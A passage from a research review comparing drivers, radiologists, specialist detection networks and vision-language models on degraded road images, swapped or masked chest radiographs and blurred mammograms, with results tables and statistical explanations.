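Xie and colleagues also used this ability to help a specialist network. A vision-language model identified the corruption and chose a matching image-restoration network, which cleaned up the image before a detector processed it. Snow had reduced the average precision of BEVFormer, a detector that locates objects in three dimensions, from 41.6 to 6.2, and restoration raised it to 33.0. For images with a reduced number of colours, however, the same procedure lowered average precision from 25.5 to 17.4. The detector receives no question from which it could guess, and its loss of precision in snow shows that it had been using the image.

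### How far the DriveBench results reach

The human sample is too small for precise comparisons. The accuracies are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 answers per condition. If so, the 33.3% in fog is five correct answers, with a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 58%. Xie and colleagues do not report how many people took part or how much driving experience they had. Their sampling reduced the chance that the same keyframe would appear under two corruptions, but did not rule it out.

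Some of the human figures are also inconsistent. The detailed perception scores average 32.4 under corruption, not the 38.32 in the main results, so people may have lost about 15 points instead of nine. Either way, it is reasonable to conclude, even from a small sample, that the corruptions removed information people needed. The main purpose of the human test was to check this.

When choosing questions for the models, the researchers favoured ones that GPT-4o could answer, which makes its result on black images more striking but less typical. All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do. The test on black images is still useful for newer models because it needs no human participants and costs very little.

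A smaller check on BDD-OIA, another set of driving images, gave more mixed results. Phi-3.5's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false answers, was 29.09 on clean images, 15.66 in snow and 15.44 with no image. Snow therefore removed nearly all the benefit of having the image, while motion blur left most of it, with a score of 27.71. The snow result is an exception to Xie and colleagues' conclusion that performance under corruption stays close to clean performance.

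### Swapping one radiograph for another

Removing the image is an imperfect test because the result depends on how a model answers without one. A model that switches to "no" when the image is missing will appear to depend heavily on images if most correct answers are "yes", and hardly at all if most are "no". The effect also varies with the questions. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a test by Felizzi and colleagues (2025) in which replacing the image with a blank placeholder lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on Italian medical questions by 27.9%. On DriveBench's perception questions, removing the image did not lower the same model's accuracy.

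Lotfinia and colleagues therefore swapped each radiograph for another patient's, so the model still received a real image. Their 2,548 questions ask either whether a finding such as pneumonia is present or whether a sentence from a report matches the image. The correct answer stays the same in a same-label swap and changes in an opposite-label swap. The question stays the same in both, so a model that answers from the question alone will not change its answer.

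The study tested eight systems with public weights. Five were conversational vision-language models, and two were language models that received only the question, as text-only controls. The eighth was a specialist system that the study calls a vision-only reference. It applies a simple classifier for each finding to features from RAD-DINO, an image encoder for radiographs, and does not use the wording of the question. Radiologists participated in a separate part of the study.

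To summarise the swaps, let *K* be the share of originally correct answers that a system keeps after a same-label swap, and *C* the share that it changes after an opposite-label swap. The swap premium is

*P* = *C* − (1 − *K*).

A system that reads every image correctly keeps every answer when the label is the same and changes every answer when the label differs, so *P* = 1. A system that always gives the same answer has *K* = 1 and *C* = 0, so *P* = 0. A system that changes half its answers at random also gets 0. The premium is therefore a safer measure than a count of changed answers, because a system can respond to the image without reading it correctly.

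The results below are percentages of each system's originally correct answers. The last column comes from a separate test in which a black rectangle covered the region that shows the finding.

| System | Kept, same label | Changed, opposite label | Swap premium | Changed, region covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifiers (specialist) | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | 6.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | 29.8 |
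| MedGemma-1.5-4B (medical) | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 17.5 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 40.0 (25 answers) |
| LLaVA-Med-7B (medical) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question, so swapping the image never changed its answers. Mistral-Small-4 changed some answers after a swap, but about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed. The other three multimodal models and the specialist used the image, but far from fully, since each left at least 40% of its correct answers unchanged when the image was swapped for one with the opposite label. All the systems fell into the same groups on CheXpert, a second dataset from another hospital.

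These averages combine findings with very different results. For pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), the four image-using systems changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers after an opposite-label swap. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of the four changed less than 6%. A model that uses the image for one diagnosis can therefore make little use of it for another.

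The swap does not show which part of the image changed the answer, because the two patients may also differ in other diseases, medical devices or how the radiograph was taken. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared only radiographs taken from the same direction, the premium for the systems that used the image was lower, at 16.1 to 33.5, but still clearly above zero.

### What the questions gave away

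In the text-only control, MedGemma-27B, a medical language model, answered "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about whether a finding was present. This helped it score 91.8% on one set of 452 questions in which the finding was always present, 4.5 points above Gemma-4 on the questions both answered. On 1,400 more evenly balanced questions it scored 46.4%, less than the 53.6% it would have scored by always answering "no".

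Lotfinia and colleagues then compared the systems on the questions that require the image. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on "yes" cases and the accuracy on "no" cases, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The specialist scored 66.0% on the questions it could answer, Gemma-4 scored 63.4%, and the text-only control scored 53.0%. On shared questions, Gemma-4 beat the control by 10.4 points and MedGemma-1.5 beat it by only 4.6. Degrading the image may therefore lower the score only slightly, even for a model that uses the image.

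Radiologists can also score lower than models when every test case is positive. Researchers chose 80 radiographs that all contained the finding and included both easy and hard cases for the models. On this set, three radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%, while the text-only control scored 83.8%, the specialist 93.8% and LLaVA-Med 100%. On a balanced set of 200 cases, half of them without the finding, both participating radiologists outscored every system. The image-using systems wrongly reported the finding in 40% to 49% of the radiographs that lacked it.

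### Radiologists and models with the evidence covered

Lotfinia and colleagues made the most direct three-way comparison, using partly covered radiographs. They placed a black rectangle over the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. For comparison, they covered an area of the same size in a far corner or at a matched position, usually the mirror image on the other side of the chest. Two radiologists, here readers A and B, saw the original and masked versions of 100 radiographs with a finding, with the versions spread across separate sessions. The researchers asked them to give their best judgement when a rectangle hid what they needed.

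The figures show the share of originally correct answers that changed. The row for models covers the three multimodal systems that used the image.

| Viewer | Marked region covered | Far corner covered | Matched position covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 38.4% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Reader B | 13.3% | 0% | not tested |
| Multimodal models | 20.5–27.7% | 4.8–5.5% | 9.6–10.8% |

By this measure, the models fell between the two radiologists. They changed significantly more answers than reader B and somewhat fewer than reader A, though the difference from reader A was not statistically significant. Reader B kept nearly 87% of correct answers with the marked region hidden. The same result from a model might be taken, perhaps wrongly, as evidence that it had not been using the image.

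The rectangle did not always remove the evidence. Fluid in the lungs can spread well beyond a box, and a finding may have several marked regions, only one of which the rectangle covered. Reader A later judged that only 50 of the 100 boxes covered the main location of the finding. On those 50, reader A changed 62.2% of correct answers and reader B 24.4%, while the models changed between 18.9% and 35.9%. Boxes that covered the main location raised the human rates by 24 and 11 points but made little consistent difference to the models. The radiologists may therefore have relied more on the finding itself than the models did, although each human figure rests on only 45 answers.

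Other features of the test could have helped the readers keep the same answers. Every masked image contained the finding, so a reader who noticed this could have answered "yes" whenever a rectangle appeared. Readers may also have remembered some patients from earlier sessions. They also viewed the radiographs at 512 × 512 pixels, whereas the models received them at 224 × 224.

The specialist, by contrast, had the highest swap premium of any system, yet on the full set of 452 marked radiographs it changed only 6.3% of its correct answers when the rectangle covered the finding. Its classifiers work from one summary of the whole image, so they may respond to widespread signs of disease or to things that accompany disease, such as medical devices. Its training images also included some of the test radiographs, which may have helped it. Whatever the cause, a network can depend on the image without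 depending much on the spot a radiologist would check. A supervisor who sees that this spot is hidden might therefore expect the network to fail when it usually would not.

### The same question about pure noise

Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced every radiograph with one fixed image of random grey noise. Such an image cannot contain a finding, so any "yes" is unfounded. The specialist answered "yes" to 76.6% of the questions. The three multimodal models that use the image answered "no" whenever they answered, though Gemma-4 declined 840 times.

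The specialist also answered "yes" to most questions (84.0%) when shown a photograph of a cat, while the three models again never answered "yes". Gemma-4 declined to answer most of the questions, usually replying "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

The specialist's design explains part of the difference. Each classifier turns any input into a probability and reports the finding if that probability exceeds one half. It cannot decline to answer, and it was not trained to handle images that aren't radiographs. A conversational model can refuse, but its "no" is harder to interpret, since it could mean either that the model detected that the image was not a radiograph or that it found no sign of disease.

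Specialist networks can also look robust without using the image, even though they have no language knowledge to fall back on. When noise replaced the radiograph, the specialist kept 65.1% of its originally correct answers, compared with 25% to 41% for the three multimodal models. It kept more only because it tended to answer "yes" to noise, and many of its originally correct answers were "yes".

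If a scanner produced a useless image, the specialist network would tend to report disease, and someone would probably look at the image and see the fault. If a multimodal model answered "no", the fault might go unnoticed. Pure noise is an extreme case, however, and these results do not predict what either system would do with a blurred radiograph, which is still recognisable as a radiograph.

### Prior knowledge and unacknowledged guessing

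Falling back on experience when an image is poor is often the right thing to do. Bayes' rule gives the reason:

odds after seeing the image = odds before seeing it × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the image would be if one answer were true than if the other were. Suppose cars at a certain junction go straight four times as often as they turn. In clear weather, the angle of a car's wheels might be 50 times more probable if the car is turning. The odds of a turn are then 50 to 4, a probability of 93%. In thick fog, the same wheels appear as a faint smudge, which is perhaps only 1.5 times more probable if the car is turning. The odds of going straight are then 4 to 1.5, a probability of 73%.

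A good driver who has to choose will say "straight" in the fog, and so will a model that always says "straight". Their answers differ only in clear weather, when the driver sees the wheels and changes the answer. An opposite-label swap tests for this change, so it can identify a model that guesses, even when the guess is sensible.

The prior also has to suit the setting where the system is used. "Going ahead" is a fair guess about most cars, although it is wrong whenever one turns. The text-only control answered "yes" to 92.6% of questions, which is a poor guess about patients because few of them have any given finding. It scored well only where the test contained only positive cases.

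Even a sensible guess can mislead if it is presented as an observation. The radiologists in the masked test knew when a rectangle hid part of the image, and the researchers had asked them to infer the rest. Qwen2-VL described evidence that did not exist when it reported no sign of turning in a black image. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Asadi and colleagues (2026) in which the most capable multimodal models also answered questions about images they had not been given. A supervisor who reads "the road ahead appears clear" needs to know whether the camera showed a clear road or the model's output was a guess. The model's confidence is not a reliable guide, since the systems that used the image were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the marked region.

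Xie and colleagues degraded images without swapping them, and Lotfinia and colleagues swapped radiographs without blurring them or adding fog-like haze. An experiment that repeated the swaps at each severity of degradation would show when a model stops using the image. If its accuracy on the correct images stays level as blur increases but the effect of swapping falls towards zero, the model has started to guess without the image. If both stay level, it is still getting the information it needs from the image.

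## Drivers, detectors and multimodal models on degraded road images

No published study appears to have tested a specialist detector, a multimodal model and drivers on the same degraded road frames. Researchers have compared them two at a time, as DriveBench did with people and conversational models. *From Filters to VLMs* (2025) comes closest to a three-way test. It used software to remove fog from road images, ran detectors on the results, and had a vision-language model and 12 people rate the quality of the cleaned images. However, neither the model nor the people had to find a pedestrian. Most of the evidence therefore comes from separate tests, each with its own images and measures.

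### Detectors in fog, rain, snow and darkness

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on about 12,400 clear daytime frames and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and darkness. They scored each detector by average precision, which summarises how many objects it finds and how many of its boxes are correct across all confidence levels. A box is correct if it has the right class and the area it shares with the true box is more than half of the two boxes' combined area.

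The table shows how much of their clear-weather score the detectors lost, as a range over all five.

| Condition | Average of four classes | Cars | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0–3% | 0–11% | 9–13% |
| Rain | 19–35% | 6–15% | 21–27% |
| Snow | 16–24% | 0–1% | 1–11% |
| Night | 50–63% | 22–34% | 35–49% |

Fog appears to have little effect on the four-class average, but the clear frames come from a different dataset and may be harder in other ways. YOLO11m, which had the highest clear-weather score, did better on buses in fog (69.3%) than in clear weather (62.3%). The foggy frames contain only 23 buses, and Mahin and colleagues recorded any improvement as a drop of zero. The scores for people are a better guide because the foggy frames contain 238 of them, and every detector lost about a tenth of its score on that class.

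The night average probably exaggerates the loss because it gives each class equal weight, although the night frames contain 2,000 cars and only 22 trucks. YOLO11m's score fell 54% on the four-class average but would have fallen about 27% if only cars and people counted. The detectors were also trained without any night images, so part of the loss comes from this gap in training rather than from information missing in the images. A carmaker would presumably also train on night footage.

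The ranking also depends on the measure. Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, kept 80% of its clear-weather score on average, while YOLO11m kept 75%. Faster R-CNN is more robust by that measure, but YOLO11m scored higher in every condition.

### Why detectors miss objects

At night, YOLO11m missed people more often than it detected people who weren't there. It found 55% of people in clear weather and 36% at night, while the share of its "person" boxes that were correct fell only from 75% to 74%.

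A detector discards every candidate box whose confidence score falls below a threshold, so a pedestrian it misses may still have been among the candidates. Fog and darkness lower these scores by weakening edges, so the box around a pedestrian might score 0.6 by day but 0.2 at night, and be discarded.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured this effect in YOLOv8x without changing its weights. They set the confidence threshold so that the detector would miss no more than about 20% of objects on clear days. With the same threshold, it missed 28% to 36% at night. Lower thresholds for night images brought the misses back within the limit, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The detector had therefore given low confidence scores to many of the objects it missed, but it had given similar scores to many places where there was no object.

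On DAWN, a smaller set of fog, rain, snow and sand images, separate thresholds for each kind of weather met the same limit with only 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. A car would need to know the weather to choose the right threshold, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably identify fog.

YOLO11m's calibration error is calculated only from the boxes it produced, so missed pedestrians do not affect it. This error, the average gap between a box's confidence and how often such boxes were correct, was 2.1 percentage points in clear weather and 1.4 at night. By this measure, the detector's confidence was slightly more reliable at night, although it found far fewer people.

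When images lose fine detail, segmentation accuracy falls most on small and thin objects. In *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, Cheng and Li (2026) added darkness, motion blur and black rectangles to street images and tested segmentation networks, which are specialist networks that assign a class to every pixel. The score for each class is the overlap between its predicted and true areas. If the paper lists its results in the dataset's standard class order, heavy motion blur lowered the score of one network, DeepLabV3+, from 98% to 84% on road and from 93% to 76% on cars, but from 78% to 46% on people and from 69% to 15% on traffic lights. An average over all classes hides these larger drops on the objects a car most needs to avoid or obey.

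Cleaning an image before running a detector on it does not always help. In *From Filters to VLMs*, a defogging network trained on synthetic fog almost completely restored a detector's performance on the same kind of fog. On real fog, the same network lowered the detector's average precision from 37.3% to 35.6%.

### Multimodal models under camera corruption

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five conversational models of up to 10 billion parameters, small enough that they might run in a car. Two of them, DriveFusionQA and Nvidia's Alpamayo, had extra training for driving. The study added synthetic glare, fog, motion blur or lens occlusion to the images in four sets of driving questions. It did not test people or detectors.

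The effects were clearest on NuScenes-QA-mini, a set of 1,117 questions about, for instance, whether an object is present, how many objects there are or what an object is doing. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Clean | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Lens occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 | 45.1 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 43.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 | 37.2 | 42.3 | 39.8 | 44.7 |
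| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 41.5 | 40.9 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 36.3 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 | 36.4 | 37.7 | 36.3 | 37.2 |

Glare was the most damaging degradation for three of the five models. The synthetic glare adds a bright spot at a random position, and at its strongest it turns a disc about 540 pixels across completely white. Any object inside the disc disappears, whereas the fog and blur in this test leave traces of it.

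DriveFusionQA scored slightly higher under every corruption than on clean images, where it had the lowest score of the models tested. It may have made little use of the images, but Mammen and colleagues ran no text-only control to check.

The models' confidence did not fall with their accuracy. Qwen3.5 gave nearly a third fewer correct answers in glare than on clean images, and its calibration error on these questions rose from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was its accuracy plus this error, or about 92% on clean images and 93% in glare.

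The researchers also tested whether an uncertainty score could separate right answers from wrong ones. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is chance. In glare, this probability fell from 67.0% to 60.0% for Qwen3.5 and from 64.7% to 52.1% for LLaVA-OneVision. A system that asked for help whenever LLaVA-OneVision's uncertainty score was high would have gained almost nothing in glare.

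On DrivingVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from French driving theory tests, no model's accuracy changed by more than 2.2 percentage points under any corruption. This is weak evidence of robustness, because accuracy on the uncorrupted images was only 45.5% to 55.8% on questions with two to four options, and knowledge of traffic rules can help with some of them.

The other two sets provide little further evidence. On STRIDE-QA, which has questions about distances and headings, the best score on clean images was 18.1%. The fourth set has only 50 questions, so Qwen3.5's eight-point gain in glare is just four more correct answers.

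Strengthening the image regions a model already attends to raised Alpamayo's accuracy on the theory questions by about seven points, on both clean and corrupted images, but made the model's confidence less reliable. The same method lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on NuScenes-QA-mini in every condition.

Low resolution removes detail much as blur does. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* tested more than 25 conversational models on driving frames from 160 × 90 to 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, but did not add fog, glare or other corruptions. It recommends 720p and reports 95% of peak performance at that resolution, although 720p is not among the six sizes it lists. Models also scored higher when the frames were further apart in time, averaging 59% at intervals of a second and 51% at a fifth of a second, probably because frames so close together look nearly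 identical.

### General models and specialists on the same frames

*A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested ten conversational models and two specialist detectors, YOLOv5 and the newer RT-DETRv4, on the same 1,126 difficult road frames, which included rain, snow, glare and unusual objects. The conversational models had to return the class and coordinates of every object. The study had no human participants.

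On frames degraded by real weather, Gemini 3, the strongest general model, had higher average precision than both specialists, YOLOv5 and RT-DETRv4, and found more of the objects. On frames that researchers had degraded artificially, YOLOv5 had the highest average precision and RT-DETRv4 found the most objects. This pattern fits the idea that broad training helps most with conditions that people often photograph.

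This advantage also depended on rulers that Zhou and colleagues drew along the edges of each image so that the models could read off coordinates. Without the rulers, Gemini 3's average precision over the whole set fell from 69.5% to 52.5%, and RT-DETRv4 scored higher than every general model on every measure. Gemini 3 may still have recognised many of the objects without them, since a box in the wrong place counts as an error even if its label is right.

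The frames have no clean versions, so the test shows which system did better in bad conditions but not how much those conditions reduced each system's performance. Cheng and Li had clean originals of the street images they used to test segmentation networks. They also gave the same images to CLIP and SigLIP, which match images to text, and to Qwen2-VL, a conversational model.

The models did so poorly on clean images that degradation could hardly lower their scores. CLIP left out at least one kind of safety-critical object in 94% of cases, SigLIP in 92% and Qwen2-VL in 72%. Under the heaviest occlusion, SigLIP's failure rate fell to 78%. When the researchers asked Qwen2-VL whether it was safe to proceed, only 4% of its replies on clean images contained a usable yes or no, and the rest counted as wrong.

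### What drivers lose

Guidi, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2024), in *Seeing the truck, but missing the cyclist*, measured how long drivers need to look at a road to notice a hazard. In each of two experiments, 80 licensed drivers watched dashcam clips lasting between 67 and 1,067 milliseconds and reported whether they had seen a hazard. The clips ended when the driver who filmed them reacted, so braking or swerving could not reveal the answer. The researchers calculated the viewing time each participant needed to answer correctly 80% of the time.

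In the second experiment, strong blur added 176 milliseconds to the time drivers needed when the hazard was a pedestrian, cyclist or animal, but had no significant effect when it was a vehicle. A car at 100 km/h travels nearly five metres in 176 milliseconds. Blur half as strong had no significant effect for either group of hazards. Drivers aged 60 to 74 needed 512 milliseconds on average, compared with 324 for younger drivers, but blur affected both age groups about equally.

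*Evaluation of Functional Impacts of Vision Impairment*, a review, describes closed-road experiments in which only 0.5 dioptres of blur, equivalent to a very weak lens, made drivers worse at recognising pedestrians at night. Steering remained accurate even under heavy blur, so a driver can stay in lane without noticing how much harder it has become to see a person in the road.

Glare acts differently from blur because it lowers contrast. In *Impact of Oncoming Headlight Glare With Cataracts* (Hwang, Tuccar-Burak and colleagues, 2018), five people with normal vision drove in a night simulator and sounded the horn when they saw a pedestrian. With clear lenses, they missed no pedestrians without glare and 0.5% with oncoming headlights. With lenses that imitated a mild cataract, which scatters light, misses rose from 0.5% to 6% with glare. With lenses that blurred vision to about the same sharpness,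 they missed 5% without glare and 6% with it.

Five people are too few for precise rates, and the outcome also depends on where the pedestrian is. In an earlier closed-road experiment that Hwang and colleagues describe, glare roughly halved the rate at which drivers detected pedestrians standing close to a fixed light source.

An ordinary eye test may not identify the drivers at risk at night. In *Contrast Sensitivity and Night Driving in Older People*, Jones, Ungewiss and colleagues (2022) tested 15 healthy drivers aged 55 to 81 in a simulator with moving headlights. The drivers' ability to see faint contrasts predicted how far away they detected a hazard, but their sharpness of vision on a standard high-contrast test was not a significant predictor.

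### The results by condition

The table lines up these results by condition. A dash means that none of the studies in this section gives a comparable figure.

| Condition | Drivers | Specialist networks | Conversational models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | – | 0–3% lower; 9–13% for people (Mahin and colleagues) | 2.8 points lower to 2.4 higher (Mammen and colleagues) |
| Night or darkness | No pedestrians missed without glare (Hwang and colleagues) | 50–63% lower; 35–49% for people (Mahin and colleagues) | Omission rate 72% clean, 70% in severe darkness (Cheng and Li) |
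| Rain | – | 19–35% lower; 21–27% for people (Mahin and colleagues) | – |
| Glare | Misses up from 0 to 0.5%, or from 0.5% to 6% with a simulated cataract (Hwang and colleagues) | – | 12.6 points lower to 1.1 higher (Mammen and colleagues) |
| Blur | 176 ms more viewing time for people and animals, no significant change for vehicles (Guidi and colleagues) | Overlap down from 77% to 43% (Cheng and Li) | 5.8 points lower to 1.0 higher (Mammen and colleagues) |

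We can't say which viewer is the most robust in any row, because the units differ too much. A driver who missed no simulated pedestrians at night did a different task, on different images, from a detector that lost half its average precision. The detector had to outline every car, bus, truck and person in the frame, including distant ones that a driver could safely ignore.

Degradation affects the detection of people more than the detection of cars, for both drivers and specialist networks. In blurred clips, drivers took longer to notice pedestrians, cyclists and animals, but not vehicles. Detectors' performance fell more for people than for cars in rain and at night, and blur harmed the segmentation of people more than that of cars. Size is the likely reason, since a truck remains visible as a large dark shape after blur has removed a cyclist's outline. The results for conversational models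 are not broken down by object type, so they do not show whether these models follow the same pattern.

### What a still frame leaves out

Motion can show details that aren't visible in a single degraded frame. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*, three people saw each sequence as a grid of stills, as the models did, and scored 54% to 63%. Five others saw it as an animation and scored 62% to 65%. The best model scored 57%, which is below the overall human baseline of 62.5% but within the range of the people who saw grids.

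It may even have been level with them. The highest scorer on the grids has the same figures in every category as one of the people who saw animations, which looks like a copying error. The other two averaged 55.5%.

The remaining gap was largest where the answer depends on movement. The best model had an F1 score of 0.88 on traffic lights, which a single frame can show, compared with 0.76 to 0.89 for people. It scored 0.14 on the car's direction of movement, compared with 0.27 to 0.58 for people. A test that uses only still images removes much of the information on which people do better.

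Large models, however, are at a disadvantage when time is short. The best model in that study took 2.4 seconds per query, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres. The delay probably includes sending the images over a network, but even a fraction of it would matter. Jocher and colleagues' detectors take at most 11.8 milliseconds, during which the same car travels about 16 centimetres.

Drivers can also slow down, and fog may lead them to do so without consciously deciding to. In *Foggy perception slows us down*, Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues (2012) asked ten drivers in a simulator to hold a target speed without a speedometer. The drivers averaged 85 km/h in clear conditions, 77 in moderate fog and 71 in dense fog. Fog made them overestimate their speed, so they slowed down.

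The effect reversed when the researchers lowered contrast equally at all distances, as a misted windscreen does. Drivers then averaged 94 to 101 km/h, although the overall loss of contrast was the same as in the fog. The choice of fog model therefore matters for any comparison with people. In a standard model of real fog, an object at distance *d* keeps a share

*e*^(−*βd*)

of its contrast, where *β* is the density of the fog. If *β* is 0.03 per metre, a pedestrian 20 metres away keeps 55% and one 100 metres away keeps 5%. Mammen and colleagues instead blended each image with patches of pale haze, which left near and far objects alike with roughly 20% to 60% of their contrast. Their fog takes more from a nearby pedestrian than real fog would and less from a distant one.

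Slowing down can make up for a good deal of lost vision. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 75 metres from 85 km/h and 57 metres from 71 km/h, a saving of 18 metres. The 176-millisecond delay that blur caused in the dashcam experiment adds only about four metres at 85 km/h. Tests on still images measure the effect of lost vision but not the benefit of driving more slowly.

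People also do better in driving experiments than they would on the road because they usually know what to look for and hazards are common. Half of Guidi and colleagues' clips contained a hazard. *Mobile Eye Tracking During Real-World Night Driving*, a review, describes an experiment by Graf and Krebs in which drivers were not told about objects beside the road. They noticed the objects later at night than by day, and high beams helped only slightly, so better lighting may do little for a driver who is not searching.

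Driving also takes attention. Jones and colleagues found that people could see fainter contrasts in a parked simulator than while holding a steady speed. They always ran the parked test first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference. Even so, a person probably sees more in a frame when studying it at a desk than they would at the wheel.

### A missed pedestrian and a wrong sentence

Accuracy counts every error equally, but on the road a missed pedestrian can cost a life, while a false alarm may cost only some unnecessary braking. Taylor and colleagues build this difference into the detector's decision. Let *λ* be the number of false alarms that a designer would accept to avoid one miss, and let *p* be the probability that a box contains a real object. Discarding the box has an expected cost of *λp*, and keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The system should therefore keep the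 box when

*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + *λ*).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, *λ* is 1 and the system keeps boxes that are at least 50% likely to be real. If a miss is 99 times worse, the threshold drops to 1%. The rule depends on accurate probabilities, which are hardest to obtain in the conditions where the rule matters most. The threshold also can't go too low in practice, because a car cannot brake for 117 false alarms in every image.

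A conversational model usually gives its most probable answer, however serious an error would be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a faint shape in the fog is a pedestrian. "The road is clear" will be right four times out of five, but with *λ* at 99 it is a very poor basis for driving on at the same speed. An unsure driver can ease off the accelerator, which does little harm and gives the shape time to become clearer. Few of the question sets offer an answer that corresponds to slowing down.

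The harm from a model's wrong statement depends on how the car uses it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that general models, which are too slow to control a car directly, could serve as a second check on the detector. A false "the road is clear" leaves the detector's decision unchanged if the model can only add warnings, but it could cause a collision if the model can cancel braking that the detector has requested.

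## Radiologists and specialist networks on blurred mammograms

*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) compared the answers of ten radiologists with those of two kinds of specialist network on the same blurred screening mammograms. It did not test any vision-language models. Road research lacks a study in which experts and specialist networks judged the same degraded images.

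The researchers used blur to find out which parts of an image each viewer relies on. If removing fine detail changes a viewer's answers, the viewer was probably using that detail. They analysed microcalcifications and soft tissue lesions separately because radiologists look for them in different ways. Microcalcifications are tiny calcium deposits that appear as white specks, and radiologists often have to zoom in to see them. Soft tissue lesions usually spread over a larger area. They include masses, patches of dense tissue in one breast only (asymmetries), and thin lines that radiate from a point where the tissue has contracted (architectural distortions).

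### How the study worked

The blur came from a Gaussian low-pass filter. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Long waves carry the broad areas of light and dark, and short waves carry edges and specks. A low-pass filter keeps the long waves and weakens the short ones. The software converts the image into its waves, multiplies each wave by

*M* = *e*^(−*D*² / 2*D*₀²)

and converts the result back into an image. Here *D* is the number of waves per millimetre of breast, and *D*₀ sets the strength of the filter. Makino and colleagues give each strength as a wavelength, from 0.17 mm for the mildest filter to 4 mm for the most severe. Under the 4 mm filter, a pattern that repeats every 4 mm keeps 61% of its contrast, one that repeats every 2 mm keeps 14%, and one that repeats every millimetre keeps almost none.

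The test set contained 720 screening exams, or 1,440 breasts. Biopsies had found cancer in 62 of these breasts and benign lesions in 356, and the other 1,022 had no biopsy. Each radiologist read every exam and decided for each breast whether it contained a malignant lesion. They saw each exam only once, so that memory could not affect the reading. For each reading, the researchers randomly picked one of nine settings, which were no filter and eight filter strengths.

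The networks processed every exam at all nine settings. One design, the deep multi-view classifier, takes all four standard views of an exam together but does not zoom in. The other, the globally-aware multiple instance classifier, takes one image, picks out suspicious patches and examines them more closely. The first design imitates how radiologists compare views, and the second imitates how they zoom in. The researchers trained five copies of each design from partly random starting weights, so that the results would not depend on a single training run. They report mainly on the second design, which was more accurate, but the first led them to the same conclusions.

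### Separating the effect of blur from the reader and the case

Each exam had only ten human readings, spread at random over nine settings. By chance, one setting could have received harder exams or more cautious radiologists. Makino and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that accounts for these differences. It treats the answer *ŷ* of viewer *r* on breast *n* at filter strength *s* as a weighted coin toss:

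*ŷ* ~ Bernoulli(*σ*(*b*_g + *μ*_n + *γ*_{s,g} + *ν*_{r,g})).

The function *σ* turns the sum in brackets into a probability between 0 and 1 that the viewer answers "malignant". The sum has four terms:

- *b*_g is the general tendency to call breasts in lesion group *g* malignant.
- *μ*_n is how suspicious this particular breast looks.
- *γ*_{s,g} is the effect of the filter at strength *s* on that lesion group.
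- *ν*_{r,g} is the personal tendency of this radiologist or network to call such lesions malignant.

If the terms add up to 1 without blur, the probability of a "malignant" answer is 73%. A filter effect of −1 lowers the sum to 0 and the probability to 50%. The networks give probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, so the researchers calibrated the probabilities on other exams and then used them directly in the model.

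The study reports two measures, predictive confidence and class separability. Predictive confidence is the filter effect *γ*, which shows whether blur makes viewers more or less inclined to answer "malignant", correct or not. Class separability shows how well viewers tell cancers from everything else. It is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of answers for the two groups. For yes-or-no answers, this is the share of cancers called malignant minus the share of other breasts called malignant, so a radiologist who flags 80% of cancers and 10% of other breasts has a separability of 0.7.

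Makino and colleagues could not match the test conditions for radiologists and networks exactly, so they compared each only with its own results on unfiltered images. The study therefore shows how blur affects each, but doesn't rank the two by accuracy.

### Different results for specks and soft tissue

For microcalcifications, filtering made both radiologists and networks less inclined to answer "malignant" and worse at distinguishing breasts with cancer from those without. The radiologists' ability to distinguish them declined steadily under mild filters and then levelled off, probably because they could no longer see the microcalcifications. The networks' ability held steady under mild filters and declined under severe ones. Slight blurring may therefore impair a radiologist's reading of a mammogram without reducing a network's performance.

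On soft tissue lesions, filtering lowered both measures for the networks but had almost no effect on either for the radiologists. Makino and colleagues conclude that the networks used fine detail that the radiologists did not need. They also considered whether the radiologists had been unable to see the mildest blur. Earlier work had found that radiologists notice simulated blur from about 0.4 mm, and three of the eight filters were below that. Leaving those three out did not change the conclusions.

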